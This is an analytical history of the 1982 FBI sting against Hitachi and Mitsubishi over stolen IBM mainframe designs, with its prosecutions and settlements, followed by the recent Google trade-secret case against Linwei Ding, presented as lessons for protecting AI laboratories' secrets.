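# The 1982 Hitachi–IBM espionage sting as a precedent for protecting AI laboratories' secrets

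## The stolen IBM workbooks and the FBI sting

In June 1982 the Federal Bureau of Investigation arrested employees of two Japanese electronics companies, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric, who had paid undercover agents for confidential IBM computer designs. The case began with the theft of ten binders of IBM documents and ended in a sting, an operation in which undercover agents offer suspects the chance to commit a crime and record them doing it. The case matters to AI laboratories because they also own designs that a rival could copy for far less than they cost to develop.

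Much of the detail comes from Marvin Wolf's *The Japanese Conspiracy*, a hostile book that argues that Japanese companies and their government set out together to capture American industries. Bentley (1989), a member of Congress from Maryland who shared that view, read part of it into the Congressional Record. Wolf relied heavily on prosecutors and on IBM's version of events, and he even points out that one Hitachi letter was dated on the fortieth anniversary of Pearl Harbor. Press reports from 1982 and the papers of a related court case support his outline, but they differ from him, and from one another, on several dates, places and sums.

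### Why the designs were worth money

Mainframes were large central computers that ran the data processing of companies and governments, and IBM dominated the business. Sayle (1982), in *Catchee Mitsubishi*, a mocking dispatch from Tokyo full of national stereotypes, put IBM's share of the world market at 70 per cent. Customers who had built up years of software for IBM machines did not want to throw it away, so other kinds of computer were hard to sell. Taiyu Kobayashi, chairman of the Japanese computer maker Fujitsu, said in 1982 that software accounted for more than 70 per cent of the cost of a system. Wolf quotes him as saying, "Being compatible was the only way to get started."

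Fujitsu and Hitachi therefore built plug-compatible computers and devices, which worked with IBM equipment and ran IBM software. A manufacturer could wait for IBM to release a new model, buy a few, take them apart and build something similar for much less than IBM had spent on development. But Wolf reckons that a copy could take three or four years to appear, by which time IBM might have released a newer model, and that even a few months' head start was worth millions in sales.

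With IBM's next generation, the 308X series, rivals stood to lose more by waiting. IBM developed the series in secrecy under the code name Adirondack and planned to deliver the first model, the 3081, in October 1981. According to Sayle, IBM had wired part of the software into the machine, so a rival needed to know the 3081's internal design to build a computer that ran the same programs. That month IBM also announced a new operating system, MVS/XA, for the 3081 and the 3083, another mainframe that it had not yet released. Industry analysts said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Spy charges strain US-Japan relations* that rivals would need six months to a year to adapt their designs to MVS/XA, while IBM went on selling.

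IBM had described the 308X designs in 27 confidential binders, the Adirondack workbooks. It treated their contents as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Hitachi had particular reason to want the workbooks because it had declined Fujitsu's invitation to join its compatible-computer project. Fujitsu employed many former IBM people and had bought 24 per cent of the company founded by Eugene Amdahl, the chief architect of an earlier IBM line.

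### The trade ministry's part

According to Wolf, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had decided by 1970 to foster a domestic computer industry that could compete with IBM and eventually replace it. The ministry paid for research, organised joint projects between companies and restricted imports of IBM computers. It also sorted the manufacturers into three groups, pairing Fujitsu with Hitachi for large machines. Kobayashi recalled that before anyone knew whether the domestic computers would work, MITI officials visited car and steel companies that the ministry had helped and told them to use the machines. IBM's share of the Japanese market fell from about 75 per cent for most of the 1960s to 27 per cent by 1979.

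MITI pursued that industrial policy openly, but no source shows that it ordered or directed the theft, and only one press report from the time says it was involved. Barnes's *Made in Japan — or stolen in California?*, a Sunday Times article of July 1982, asserted that the arrested men belonged to an intelligence operation run by the Japanese government, with agents' reports passing through the overseas offices of the Japan External Trade Organisation to a clearing house at MITI. Barnes cited no document or named witness for this. The one analyst he quoted on Japanese methods, Selig Gertszis, described companies sending small teams of "liaison officers" to do "legal or quasi-legal" spying. Wolf would have had every reason to trace the theft to the ministry, but he traces it only as far as Hitachi's senior management. The FBI believed that Mitsubishi's buyers did not know Hitachi was after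 similar material, which also fits poorly with central direction.

### From Poughkeepsie to Tokyo

Federal prosecutors traced the leak to Raymond Cadet, a computer scientist who had worked at IBM's laboratories in Poughkeepsie, New York. They said Cadet took ten of the 27 workbooks out of IBM in November 1980. Each was a ring binder of 40 to 200 pages. Cadet next worked for National Advanced Systems, which sold Hitachi's computers in the United States and was a Silicon Valley subsidiary of the chip maker National Semiconductor. His boss, Barry Saffaie, learned about the binders and, prosecutors alleged, made several photocopies. In the summer of 1981 Saffaie flew to Japan and, the Justice Department said, delivered a set to Hitachi.

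No court verdict supports this part of the story. A grand jury indicted Cadet, Saffaie and a third defendant, Tabassom Ayazi, on 30 June 1982, but that autumn the trial judge dismissed the charges because the government refused to hand over material he had ordered it to disclose. Wolf's account ends with the dismissal, but an appeals court reversed it in 1984 and returned the case to the trial court (*United States of America v. Raymond J. Cadet*, opinion by Judge Alarcon). By then, Saffaie's lawyer had also said he knew of a document showing that everything in the workbooks was already public, which would mean they held no trade secrets.

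IBM spent more than $50 million a year on security, but according to Wolf, it learned where the binders had gone only because Kenji Hayashi, a senior engineer at Hitachi, mentioned them to Maxwell Paley, a Californian computer consultant who had spent 21 years at IBM. The two men dealt with each other regularly. A few weeks after Saffaie's trip, Paley offered Hayashi a study of the 308X series that his firm, Palyn Associates, had compiled from legitimate sources. Hayashi replied that he did not need it. He said he already had nine of the Adirondack binders (prosecutors counted ten), listed them by number, and said he would like to see any others Paley could find.

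Paley knew that Hitachi should not have the binders. Although Hitachi provided about a fifth of his firm's business, he telephoned his friend Bob Evans, an IBM vice-president in charge of engineering, and told him that Hitachi had somehow got hold of IBM's "crown jewels". By then, at least nine months had passed since the binders left Poughkeepsie, if the prosecutors' date is right.

### IBM's own check in Tokyo

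IBM first assigned Richard Callahan, a security man who had worked for the FBI and the federal narcotics bureau, to get proof. It also recruited Paley as a double agent. Paley sent Hayashi a telex suggesting he might be able to supply more workbooks, then flew to Tokyo with Callahan and a colleague, Robert Domenico.

On 2 October 1981 Paley met Hayashi at the Imperial Hotel and gave him a handwritten index to the full set. Paley said that his firm did not deal in confidential information but that he might find someone who did. He said he would need to see a few of Hitachi's copies to be sure of recognising the genuine workbooks. Four days later Hayashi brought him three of the binders and a list of other things Hitachi wanted. Callahan identified the binders as stolen IBM property.

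IBM could ignore the theft, sue Hitachi or go to the Justice Department. Ignoring it would have invited more thefts. A civil suit might have dragged on for years and could have ended in a settlement that kept the affair quiet. Wolf writes that IBM wanted Hitachi to get the publicity. IBM had a reputation for pursuing people who took its secrets. Time's *A vigilant internal security force fights industrial spying* reported that three months after the arrests, IBM dismissed three senior employees at their desks and sued them the same day, accusing them of trying to sell secrets about its personal computer.

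Sources disagree about when the FBI became involved. The government told the court that Callahan and another IBM employee briefed agents in Washington on 29 October 1981, and that the FBI made all the decisions from that day on. But according to FBI affidavits cited in defence requests that Alarcon reproduces, an agent, Kenneth Thompson, saw volumes of the workbooks on 23 October. An FBI spokesman told the press that the bureau first heard of the matter in November, from a confidential source. The timing mattered because the defendants wanted to show that IBM was running the investigation and using the FBI to hurt a competitor.

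### Glenmar Associates

The FBI was already running an undercover operation called PENGEM, short for "Penetrate Gray Electronics Market", behind a supposed consulting firm named Glenmar Associates. Its agents had been looking for stolen components on their way to the Soviet bloc, and IBM was helping to train them to pass as electronics buyers. The Justice Department switched the emphasis to goods bound for Japan. Wolf puts Glenmar's office in San Jose, while Time's *Now, from the FBI* and other press reports put it in neighbouring Santa Clara.

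Hayashi came to Las Vegas in November 1981. Paley introduced him to Callahan, who was playing a rather disreputable retired lawyer named Richard Kerrigan. A few hours later Callahan introduced him to Alan Garretson, an FBI agent posing as "Al Harrison", the president of Glenmar, who could get IBM material. Time's version, in which Hitachi and Mitsubishi had both "approached the fake firm" by January, leaves out these introductions. For Hitachi, at least, IBM's man and the FBI arranged the meeting, though in response to a request Hayashi had already made.

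The first delivery to Hitachi was a visit to see the IBM 3380, a new disk drive. The aircraft-engine maker Pratt & Whitney had one at its plant in Hartford, Connecticut, and Garretson took a Hitachi engineer, Jun Naruse, there in November. Wolf says the visit was in the evening and the agents pretended to bribe their way in; Time and Sayle say it was at five in the morning. Pratt & Whitney's managers knew about the plan and had supplied false badges. Sayle describes the two men hiding in a darkened room while a guard opened a combination lock, and Garretson warning Naruse to keep the surroundings out of his photographs because they might reveal the location. Time reports that Naruse handed over $3,000 in hundred-dollar bills that night. According to Sayle, he paid another $7,000 for the drive's maintenance manuals three days after the visit.

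Hayashi then sent Garretson a "consultation service contract" and asked for the design of the 3081. Negotiations went on for months in Las Vegas, Hawaii and elsewhere while the FBI recorded them. Wolf writes that the agents took care to tell each new Hitachi participant that the deal was illegal, and that hundreds of hours of tape prove they did. This is consistent with the FBI affidavit quoted in Time, which says that Naruse conceded in a taped telephone call that there could be "real trouble for Hitachi" if the deal went wrong. Hayashi also explained on video how to declare a $10,000 shipment as worth $500 on the customs papers. Isao Ohnishi, a Hitachi software specialist, had carried blank tapes out of Japan on IBM reels and declared them at $10 so that he could bring the same number back with IBM's software on them.

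### Reaching the managers

The FBI wanted to know who had authorised this. Garretson and Callahan invented two senior IBM executives, close to retirement, who could obtain almost anything and wanted to be paid in a way that avoided tax. They said the executives would go ahead only if a Hitachi official of similar rank personally assured them of secrecy.

Hayashi arranged for Kisaburo Nakazawa, the head of one of Hitachi's computer factories, to meet the agents at the St. Francis Hotel in San Francisco. (Wolf says the factory was at Odawara; Time says Kanagawa, and the first newspaper reports also mention the general manager of the Kanagawa works.) Hitachi drew up a full schedule of business in the city as cover for the trip. Callahan, pretending to worry about who else might know, got Nakazawa to sketch the company's organisation. The documents were each stamped "IBM Secret" in red, and Nakazawa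 promised to copy them by hand rather than photocopy them. This meeting is the strongest evidence in Wolf's account against the idea that a few overeager engineers acted alone, but it doesn't show how far above Nakazawa the knowledge went. The prosecutor Herb Hoffman told Wolf that Hayashi had claimed authority to spend up to $1 million.

Mitsubishi Electric became involved separately, in January 1982. It then sold only small business computers but planned to release a plug-compatible machine the following year. Takaya Ishida, who headed a computer planning group at the company, met Garretson in Santa Clara and asked about the same 3380 disk drive. Garretson quoted $75,000 for information he would have to get through "shady channels". According to Sayle, the Mitsubishi men offered to set up a dummy company to hide the payments, paid $6,375 and promised another $19,500. The total is close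 to the $26,000 the FBI announced.

### What the bait cost IBM

IBM had to supply real secrets to keep the operation going. The FBI had expected to finish in "two weeks or so", but the operation took more than seven months because the agents kept trying to draw in more people, and more senior ones, and Hitachi asked for more with each delivery. Callahan and the FBI told IBM that an airtight case against Hitachi's top management required satisfying Hitachi's "wish list", and IBM reluctantly agreed.

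Collecting the material was awkward. It was scattered among laboratories, factories and customers' premises, and one item Hitachi requested, a piece of hardware called a backboard, was so large that Callahan asked whether he should send somebody with a big overcoat. IBM also had to gather the material without its own employees learning of the operation.

It is hard to judge how much IBM gave away. Wolf describes "substantial amounts" of hardware, software and information that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. *Plot to Steal IBM Data Is Charged to Japanese* (Potts and Thornton, 1982), the first detailed newspaper account, published in the Washington Post, suggests that IBM gave away less. It reports that the agent had handed over "some documents" for an earlier payment of $122,000, and that the arrests followed the much larger final payment. The secrets were also quickly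 losing value. Hitachi paid $250,000 for a program that it could have bought openly for $100,000 if it had waited a little. By June IBM had told the FBI "no more", adding that much of what Hitachi still wanted would soon be on sale.

Sayle reports that the Tokyo police asked how papers IBM had lent out as bait could count as stolen property. He answers that the charge was conspiracy, which did not depend on whether the goods were really stolen.

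### The arrests

Hitachi arranged to wire $495,000 to Glenmar, and on 22 June 1982 Hayashi and two colleagues went to the firm's office to collect the documents. FBI agents were waiting there to arrest them. Later that day, customs officers in San Francisco boarded a Japan Air Lines jet about to leave for Tokyo and arrested Tomizoh Kimura, a Mitsubishi engineer with IBM tapes in his luggage.

The FBI put the total paid by the two companies at $648,000. Hitachi paid $622,000 of that, which included the earlier $122,000 and a final payment that the Post rounds to $500,000. Mitsubishi paid the other $26,000. Wolf gives a similar figure for Hitachi, "some $600,000".

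Sources differ on how many men were charged and arrested. The Post reported 18 men charged, six of them under arrest in California and 12 still in Japan. Time counted only employees of the two big companies, 12 from Hitachi and five from Mitsubishi, with five under arrest. Sayle wrote of nine arrests. Eighteen is the best-supported number for those charged, and The Christian Science Monitor repeated it in July in *Mitsubishi to fight IBM theft charges* (1982), after a grand jury had indicted Mitsubishi Electric itself. The Justice Department soon dropped the charges against Kimura, the man on the plane, because it did not have enough evidence to support an indictment, the same newspaper reported in *Case dropped against one in Japanese-IBM case* (1982).

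Both companies admitted making the payments but said their employees had believed Glenmar was an honest research firm selling information from legal sources. Mitsubishi called the accusations "a terrible mistake". Hitachi's explanation was difficult to reconcile with the false customs values and Nakazawa's promise to copy stamped secrets by hand. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hitachi charges entrapment* reports that the company's lawyers then claimed entrapment instead. Time's *Hitachi pleads guilty* reports its later guilty plea.

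## The prosecutions, the settlement and their effects

Prosecutors charged the Hitachi and Mitsubishi men with conspiring to transport stolen property in foreign commerce, alleging that they had agreed to take stolen IBM material to Japan. Time reported that each count carried a fine of $10,000 and up to five years in prison. A grand jury in San Jose also indicted Hitachi itself.

Nobody was charged with stealing trade secrets, because no federal law made that a crime until the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. *Prosecution Options for Trade Secret Thefts* (N. M. Spain, 1983), an article in a magazine for security managers, lists the laws prosecutors had to rely on instead, including the National Stolen Property Act and the statutes on conspiracy, mail fraud and wire fraud. Spain thought that gaps in federal and state law made convictions difficult.

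Congress wrote the stolen-property law during the Depression with goods in mind, and courts later held that it did not cover information with no physical form. The law suited Hitachi's purchases fairly well because they included paper, tapes and hardware that had to be carried or shipped across the Pacific. An engineer who had memorised the 3081's design and described it over the telephone would probably have been much harder to prosecute.

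The conspiracy charge also spared prosecutors from having to show that IBM's bait had been stolen. In a passage of Wolf's book that Bentley read into the record, the prosecutor, Herb Hoffman, says that stealing trade secrets was the only conviction available, "since IBM gave them everything they took out of the country". He was speaking loosely, because the offence was conspiracy, but his remark shows that the sting had limited what he could charge.

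### Hitachi's defence

The Christian Science Monitor reported in August 1982 that Hitachi's lawyers planned to seek dismissal on grounds of entrapment, the defence that the government induced a crime the defendant was not already disposed to commit. The lawyers could cite Paley's telex and the two invented IBM executives as evidence of inducement.

It was much harder to argue that Hitachi's staff had not been disposed to commit the crime. Hayashi had the stolen workbooks, and had asked Paley for the others, before IBM or the FBI knew anything about it. The recordings also counted against the company, including Naruse's remark about "real trouble for Hitachi". Wolf describes an occasion when the agents provided a tape that supposedly had to be back at IBM on Monday. Hitachi sent a man from San Francisco to copy it over the weekend, and Garretson complained that he took seven hours over a five-minute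 job. Hitachi's men also suggested that the agents could get future work if they did well, and they haggled over prices throughout, which people pushed into a crime by the FBI would be unlikely to do.

Hitachi also filed five binders of motions. In Hoffman's summary, they argued that IBM had set the company up and that the government had let IBM control the investigation for competitive reasons. IBM was closer to the operation than an ordinary victim, since Callahan played one of the main undercover roles, and it stood to gain commercially if Hitachi lost. None of this would have shown that Hayashi and his colleagues were innocent, but a judge could have dismissed the case if the government's conduct had been bad enough. Hitachi pleaded guilty before the judge heard the motions.

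Hoffman went too far in thinking that the plea destroyed Hitachi's credibility, because the company had other reasons to settle. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hitachi says IBM issue may be met out of court* reports that a Hitachi official said the company's plea deal with the US authorities was connected with talks on IBM's civil suit. The government may also have wanted to avoid a hearing. It had already lost the charges in the related case against Cadet and Saffaie, for the time being, by refusing to hand over documents, and Hitachi's motions about IBM's role might have led to similar demands for documents.

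### The sentences

Judge Spencer Williams passed sentence in San Francisco on 8 February 1983. He fined Hitachi $10,000, Hayashi $10,000, which was the maximum, and Isao Ohnishi $4,000. Hitachi paid all $24,000. Williams sent neither man to prison. Hoffman, the prosecutor, explained that the men had acted on their superiors' instructions, and that the important thing was to convict the company and have it admit in court that it had tried to steal IBM's plans. *Hitachi Ltd*, an unsigned company profile from the late 1980s, reports that two employees received jail sentences, but the prosecutor's account is more reliable.

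Tom Yoshida, a US citizen who ran a small import firm and had shipped material to Japan for Hitachi, held out longer. In May 1983 he pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. The Christian Science Monitor called him the last remaining defendant in the Hitachi case, evidently not counting the men in Japan.

After Hitachi pleaded guilty, Mitsubishi Electric said it would keep to its plea of not guilty, and it was due to stand trial in San Francisco on 19 July 1983. Its indictment also named three employees and one other person, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and IBM had sued the company as well. Wolf follows only Hitachi and does not give the outcome of Mitsubishi's case, so the record of what the prosecutions achieved covers only Hitachi.

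### The men who stayed in Japan

According to Wolf, the FBI found that 11 Hitachi executives were directly involved, from Hayashi and Ohnishi up to the factory head Nakazawa. Nine of the accused employees had gone back to Japan before the arrests. When Wolf wrote, none of the nine had stood trial in either country, and Hitachi had only moved them to other jobs. Yasukichi Hatano, the director in charge of computer operations, lost that responsibility but kept his seat on the board. The judge had spared two employees because they followed orders, and he could not reach anyone who might have given those orders.

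The United States could have requested the men's extradition under a treaty the two governments had signed in Tokyo in March 1978 (*Treaty on extradition*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1980). Wolf reports that the Justice Department had not decided whether to try. The Japanese government would have given it little encouragement. According to Time, several newspapers had reported in 1982 that the prime minister, Zenko Suzuki, had tentatively decided against extradition.

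An extradition request could also have failed under the double criminality rule. Japan's Ministry of Justice explains in *International Cooperation* that, unless a treaty provides otherwise, Japan extradites only if the act would be punishable by at least three years' imprisonment under both countries' laws. The Tokyo police had already questioned whether IBM's bait counted as stolen. Wolf adds that stings were illegal in Japan except in drug cases.

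The Justice Department most likely never pressed a request to extradite Hitachi's employees from Japan. No Japanese court refused one, because the first refusal of any American extradition request came in 2004, according to The Japan Times' *Lessons from the Okamoto case* (2004). In that case, the Tokyo High Court ruled in favour of Takashi Okamoto, a medical researcher whom a US grand jury had indicted for stealing trade secrets, including DNA samples used in Alzheimer's research, from an Ohio laboratory. The court found that he had committed no offence that would warrant extradition. The ruling suggests that the Justice Department could have lost if it had pressed a request for the Hitachi employees.

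Japanese newspapers and commentators were more interested in the FBI's conduct than in Hitachi's. The Asahi Shimbun, the country's second-largest daily, ran a front-page story reporting suspicions that the arrests were a political action against Japan, and commentators denounced the operation as entrapment. Wolf complains that the papers called it the "IBM industrial espionage" case, as if IBM had been the offender, though the phrase could just as well mean espionage against IBM. His evidence about the public is thin and consists mostly of remarks that Shoichi Saeki, a professor of American literature, overheard in the sauna of his sports club. One man there called the sting "a really filthy trick", and Saeki himself thought that setting up a bogus consulting company was what con men did.

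### IBM's civil suit

IBM sued Hitachi and National Semiconductor in September 1982, accusing them of unfair competition through the use of its confidential material, Time reported. Hitachi settled about a year later. Wolf lists the terms:

- Hitachi would return all the stolen IBM material it had.
- It would name everyone who had offered it IBM secrets.
- For five years, IBM could inspect Hitachi's new data-processing products before they went on sale.

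The inspections let IBM look for its own designs in Hitachi's machines. Returning the documents could not solve the whole problem, because Hitachi's engineers would still know what they had read. If the prosecutors' account is right, Hitachi had held the first workbooks for about two years by then. The inspections also gave IBM an early view of a competitor's products, which was what Hitachi had wanted from IBM. Hitachi did not admit that it had used any of the secrets in new products, and when Wolf wrote, it had not compensated IBM for the expense of the case.

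The amount Hitachi paid IBM afterwards is less certain. The profile *Hitachi Ltd* says that under the out-of-court settlement, Hitachi paid royalties of $40 million to $46 million a year. It cites no source, so the figure is best treated as an estimate. Some payment is plausible, because the trade publication Tech Monitor later noted that Hitachi had its own licensed rewrite of MVS, IBM's mainframe operating system.

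### Whether the theft was worth it

The criminal case cost Hitachi very little. The company paid $622,000 to the undercover agents and $24,000 in fines, a total of $646,000 before lawyers' fees. According to Time, its computer business had taken in $1.4 billion the year before, so the fines equaled nine minutes of revenue and the total about four hours.

Releasing a product earlier could easily have repaid the $646,000. If the stolen material saved Hitachi six months, the low end of the analysts' estimate for adapting to MVS/XA, and the company made an illustrative ten cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it would have needed about $6.5 million in extra sales to cover that sum. This is less than 1 per cent of its computer business's revenue for half a year. Hitachi seems to have valued time highly, since it paid $150,000 above the future list price to get a single program a few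 months early.

The royalties could change the answer. If Hitachi paid IBM $40 million to $46 million a year for five years, the total was $200 million to $230 million, more than 300 times the cost of the criminal case. At the same profit margin, Hitachi would have needed at least $2 billion in extra sales to earn that back. A few months' head start was unlikely to bring in that much.

But the royalties were probably not mainly a punishment for the theft. They presumably paid for a licence to sell software that Hitachi's customers needed. Fujitsu, which was not a defendant in the 1982 case, also agreed to pay IBM royalties in 1983, and its payments were larger. If Hitachi would have had to buy a licence anyway, only the amount above the normal price should count as a deterrent, and that amount is unknown. A company planning a similar theft would also consider its chances of being caught.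 IBM found out about this one only because Hayashi mentioned the binders to Paley.

### Sales after the arrests

Wolf claims that Hitachi's sales rose in the months after the affair became public, but he gives no totals. He quotes the editor-in-chief of Nikkei Computer magazine as saying that many IBM users were considering switching to Hitachi. He also reports that the US Social Security Administration bought two Hitachi computers for $7 million because they were cheaper than IBM's and performed equally well. That order was worth more than ten times what Hitachi had paid the agents and the court.

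*Hitachi Ltd*, which also gives no figures, reports by contrast that many American companies cancelled orders or refused shipments when the news came out, just as Hitachi was beginning a full-scale marketing campaign in the United States. Both accounts could be true if Hitachi gained customers in Japan while it lost them in America. Even a clear rise in sales would not prove that the stolen designs had helped. The prosecution did not drive Hitachi out of the business. Tech Monitor reported that by about 1987 the German computer company Comparex was strongly favouring Hitachi's IBM-compatible machines over Fujitsu's.

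The publicity also did not stop people from offering IBM's secrets for sale, if IBM's account of a later case is right. Seven weeks after the arrests, Martin Alpert, president of an Ohio electronics firm called Tecmar, telephoned IBM to say that one of its managers, William Erdman, had offered him what seemed to be confidential information. IBM persuaded Alpert to continue the negotiations and tape them. According to IBM's court papers, reported in Time, Erdman proposed to sell Tecmar about 40 designs for products that worked with IBM's personal computer. IBM dismissed Erdman and two other employees that September. Erdman's lawyer said he was innocent.

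### The dispute with Fujitsu

Arbitrators, not a criminal court, settled IBM's separate dispute with Fujitsu. Wolf repeats a former Fujitsu employee's claim that the company had virtually all of IBM's secret documents, but IBM's complaint was about copyright. According to Time, IBM accused Fujitsu in 1982 of illegally copying its operating-system software for use in compatible machines. The following year Fujitsu agreed to pay IBM a royalty on each sale of its own operating system. The companies continued to disagree, and the case went to the American Arbitration Association. In 1987 the arbitrators replaced the royalties with a lump sum, and they announced the amount in November 1988.

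Fujitsu paid or owed IBM a total of $833.2 million. Tech Monitor breaks this down into $65 million for programs distributed before 1983, $406.2 million paid between 1983 and 1987, an estimated $124.8 million paid after that, and $237.2 million then still to come. The payments for 1983 to 1987 averaged at least $80 million a year, about twice the reported figure for Hitachi.

Observers disagreed about who had won. Jonathan Fram, an analyst at the investment bank Bear Stearns, told Time that IBM had pulled off a "masterstroke" by getting its main rival to admit that it stole. But Tech Monitor reported that the arbitrators had made no finding of improper conduct. Fujitsu had always maintained that it relied only on unprotected information. Tech Monitor considered Fujitsu the clear winner, because it could now sell its software without customers worrying that IBM would sue them. By then, however,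 the dispute had ended Fujitsu's agreement with Siemens, which used to sell Fujitsu's mainframes in Europe.

Fujitsu also won controlled access to IBM's new software. It had to set up a secured facility in Japan, where its staff could examine IBM's restricted manuals and source code, the human-readable text of a program. An independent supervisor and members of the arbitration board would decide what went in, and nothing could go in until IBM had released it to customers. Fujitsu could take out only interface information, which describes what a program does but not how. It could use this information to write its own software that would run the same applications and exchange data with IBM's systems.

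For running applications, the arrangement covered programs that IBM released before 25 June 1997, but for networking and data sharing it ended on 1 January 1994. Fujitsu would pay for this access every year, with the first year estimated at $25.7 million to $51.3 million. The arbitrators kept authority over disputes between the companies until November 2002, and neither could challenge their rulings in court. IBM had the same right to examine Fujitsu's software but said it had no plans to use it.

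## Two recent cases at Google and OpenAI

AI companies' secrets include model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. Algorithmic insights are techniques and design knowledge that improve models or make them cheaper to train. A rival can use these insights to build its own models, and an employee who understands one may be able to pass it on in conversation.

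The companies also have confidential designs for the hardware and software they use in training. The largest models do not fit on a single chip, so engineers connect thousands of chips and divide the work among them. The Wire China, a news magazine about Chinese business, writes that this can cut training time from years to possibly weeks. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took designs of this kind. Prosecutors accuse an engineer at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, of hiding a recorder in a room where executives discussed research and plans. They have not charged either man with taking model weights.

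### The two offences in the Economic Espionage Act

In 1982, prosecutors relied on a stolen-property law. The Economic Espionage Act later gave them two offences written specifically for trade secrets. To prove one of them, theft of trade secrets, they must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took or copied it without permission. They must also show that he meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and that he intended to harm the owner or knew that the owner would be harmed.

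Economic espionage also requires a trade secret and a deliberate taking, but prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a body it controls, which can include a state-owned company. Each count carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), compared with 10 years and $250,000 for theft of trade secrets.

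A person can commit economic espionage even if no foreign government asked for the theft. Before his trial, Ding argued that he could not have committed the offence because no government had sponsored or coordinated what he did. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this, Courthouse News reported, along with Ding's argument that the offence required him to have disclosed the secrets. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, took the same view of state sponsorship when it upheld the conviction of Zheng, a General Electric engineer who had sent turbine secrets to himself and a co-conspirator in China while building turbine businesses there. Prosecutors must still prove what the defendant intended or knew, which is hard if no official appears in the evidence.

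### How Ding copied Google's designs

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on its AI data centres. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his company laptop. He then turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account, starting with 129 files on 21 May 2022. That month he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, which in June offered him the job of chief technology officer.

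Ding took more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, the network cards that connect the machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Wire China gives a total of more than 14,000 pages, which includes everything he uploaded. The government said 2,425 of those pages contained secrets.

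Ding seems to have thought the rules covered documents but not what he had learned from them. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell the company's software staff about Google's internal website. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that "knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. He was only partly right, because engineers can take their general skills to a new employer, but the Act also protects secrets that have no physical form.

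By early 2023 he was founding a company, Zhisuan, while still working at Google. That November he presented it in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator. On one slide, he claimed that his team had developed Google's computing platform and proposed to replicate and upgrade it for China.

### How Google found out

Google's security staff noticed part of the copying but misjudged it. In early December 2023 they saw that Ding had uploaded 66 files to his personal account. Some of the files contained information about employees, so they suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding was in China, but he had given his badge to an intern in California and asked her to swipe it from time to time so that he would seem to be at the office. He told Fuller that he was not looking for another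 job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and Fuller closed the case.

Ding resigned on 26 December. Two or three days later, someone outside Google, whose identity is not public, told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google suspended Ding's access within about an hour, and its investigators then found the rest of the uploads in his laptop's activity logs. The company referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents broke down his door the next morning, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing. The evidence came from the logs, Ding's messages and his sales pitches; neither Google nor the FBI had staged an undercover purchase.

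Google's systems had been recording the uploads for more than a year and a half. A member of its security team testified that Ding's copying method removed details, such as authors' names and folder locations, that the monitoring software used to flag confidential files. The software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". The volume of data helps explain the earlier failure, but not why Fuller accepted Ding's signature without finding the other uploads.

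By the time the tip arrived, the first files had been in Ding's personal account for 19 months. He had downloaded the stolen material to his own computer that December. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone, but they alleged that he had sent MiraclePlus a demonstration video presenting Google's technology as his own product. Google's logs showed that a MiraclePlus executive had watched it.

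### The verdict and the acquittal

After an 11-day trial in January 2026, the jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of each offence, with one pair of counts for each category of trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that he took the notes for his own use and that the information was less valuable than the government claimed. Their expert witness thought it "very implausible" that anyone could use the documents to replicate Google's system or parts of it. Even if that is right, the theft charges didn't require prosecutors to show that Ding could have built a working copy.

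Chhabria doubted the espionage charges well before the trial. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that he found it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit China rather than himself, through an opportunity that China offered. Chhabria let the charges proceed because prosecutors had evidence that Ding wanted to serve clients linked to the Chinese government. In June 2026 he refused Ding a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, but put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government.

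On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were "affiliated with the government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The ruling was consistent with his earlier view that economic espionage does not require a government's involvement. Prosecutors still had to prove what Ding intended or knew, and they had less evidence of that without any government-affiliated colleagues to point to.

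Adams and Brown (2026) point out in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that the timing of the evidence also hurt the prosecution. Much of the evidence about state bodies dates from late 2023, months after the uploads the Justice Department described. In November Ding reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was willing to invest 10 million yuan. Around early December he applied to a government talent programme in the city, writing that he planned to help China develop world-class computing infrastructure. These contacts show that he was ready to work with the state by then, but not that he had this in mind when he uploaded the files. Prosecutors can answer that he downloaded the files to his own computer in December, after approaching Lingang.

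### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding for the seven thefts to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), a reporter at the legal news service MLex, gives $2,500.

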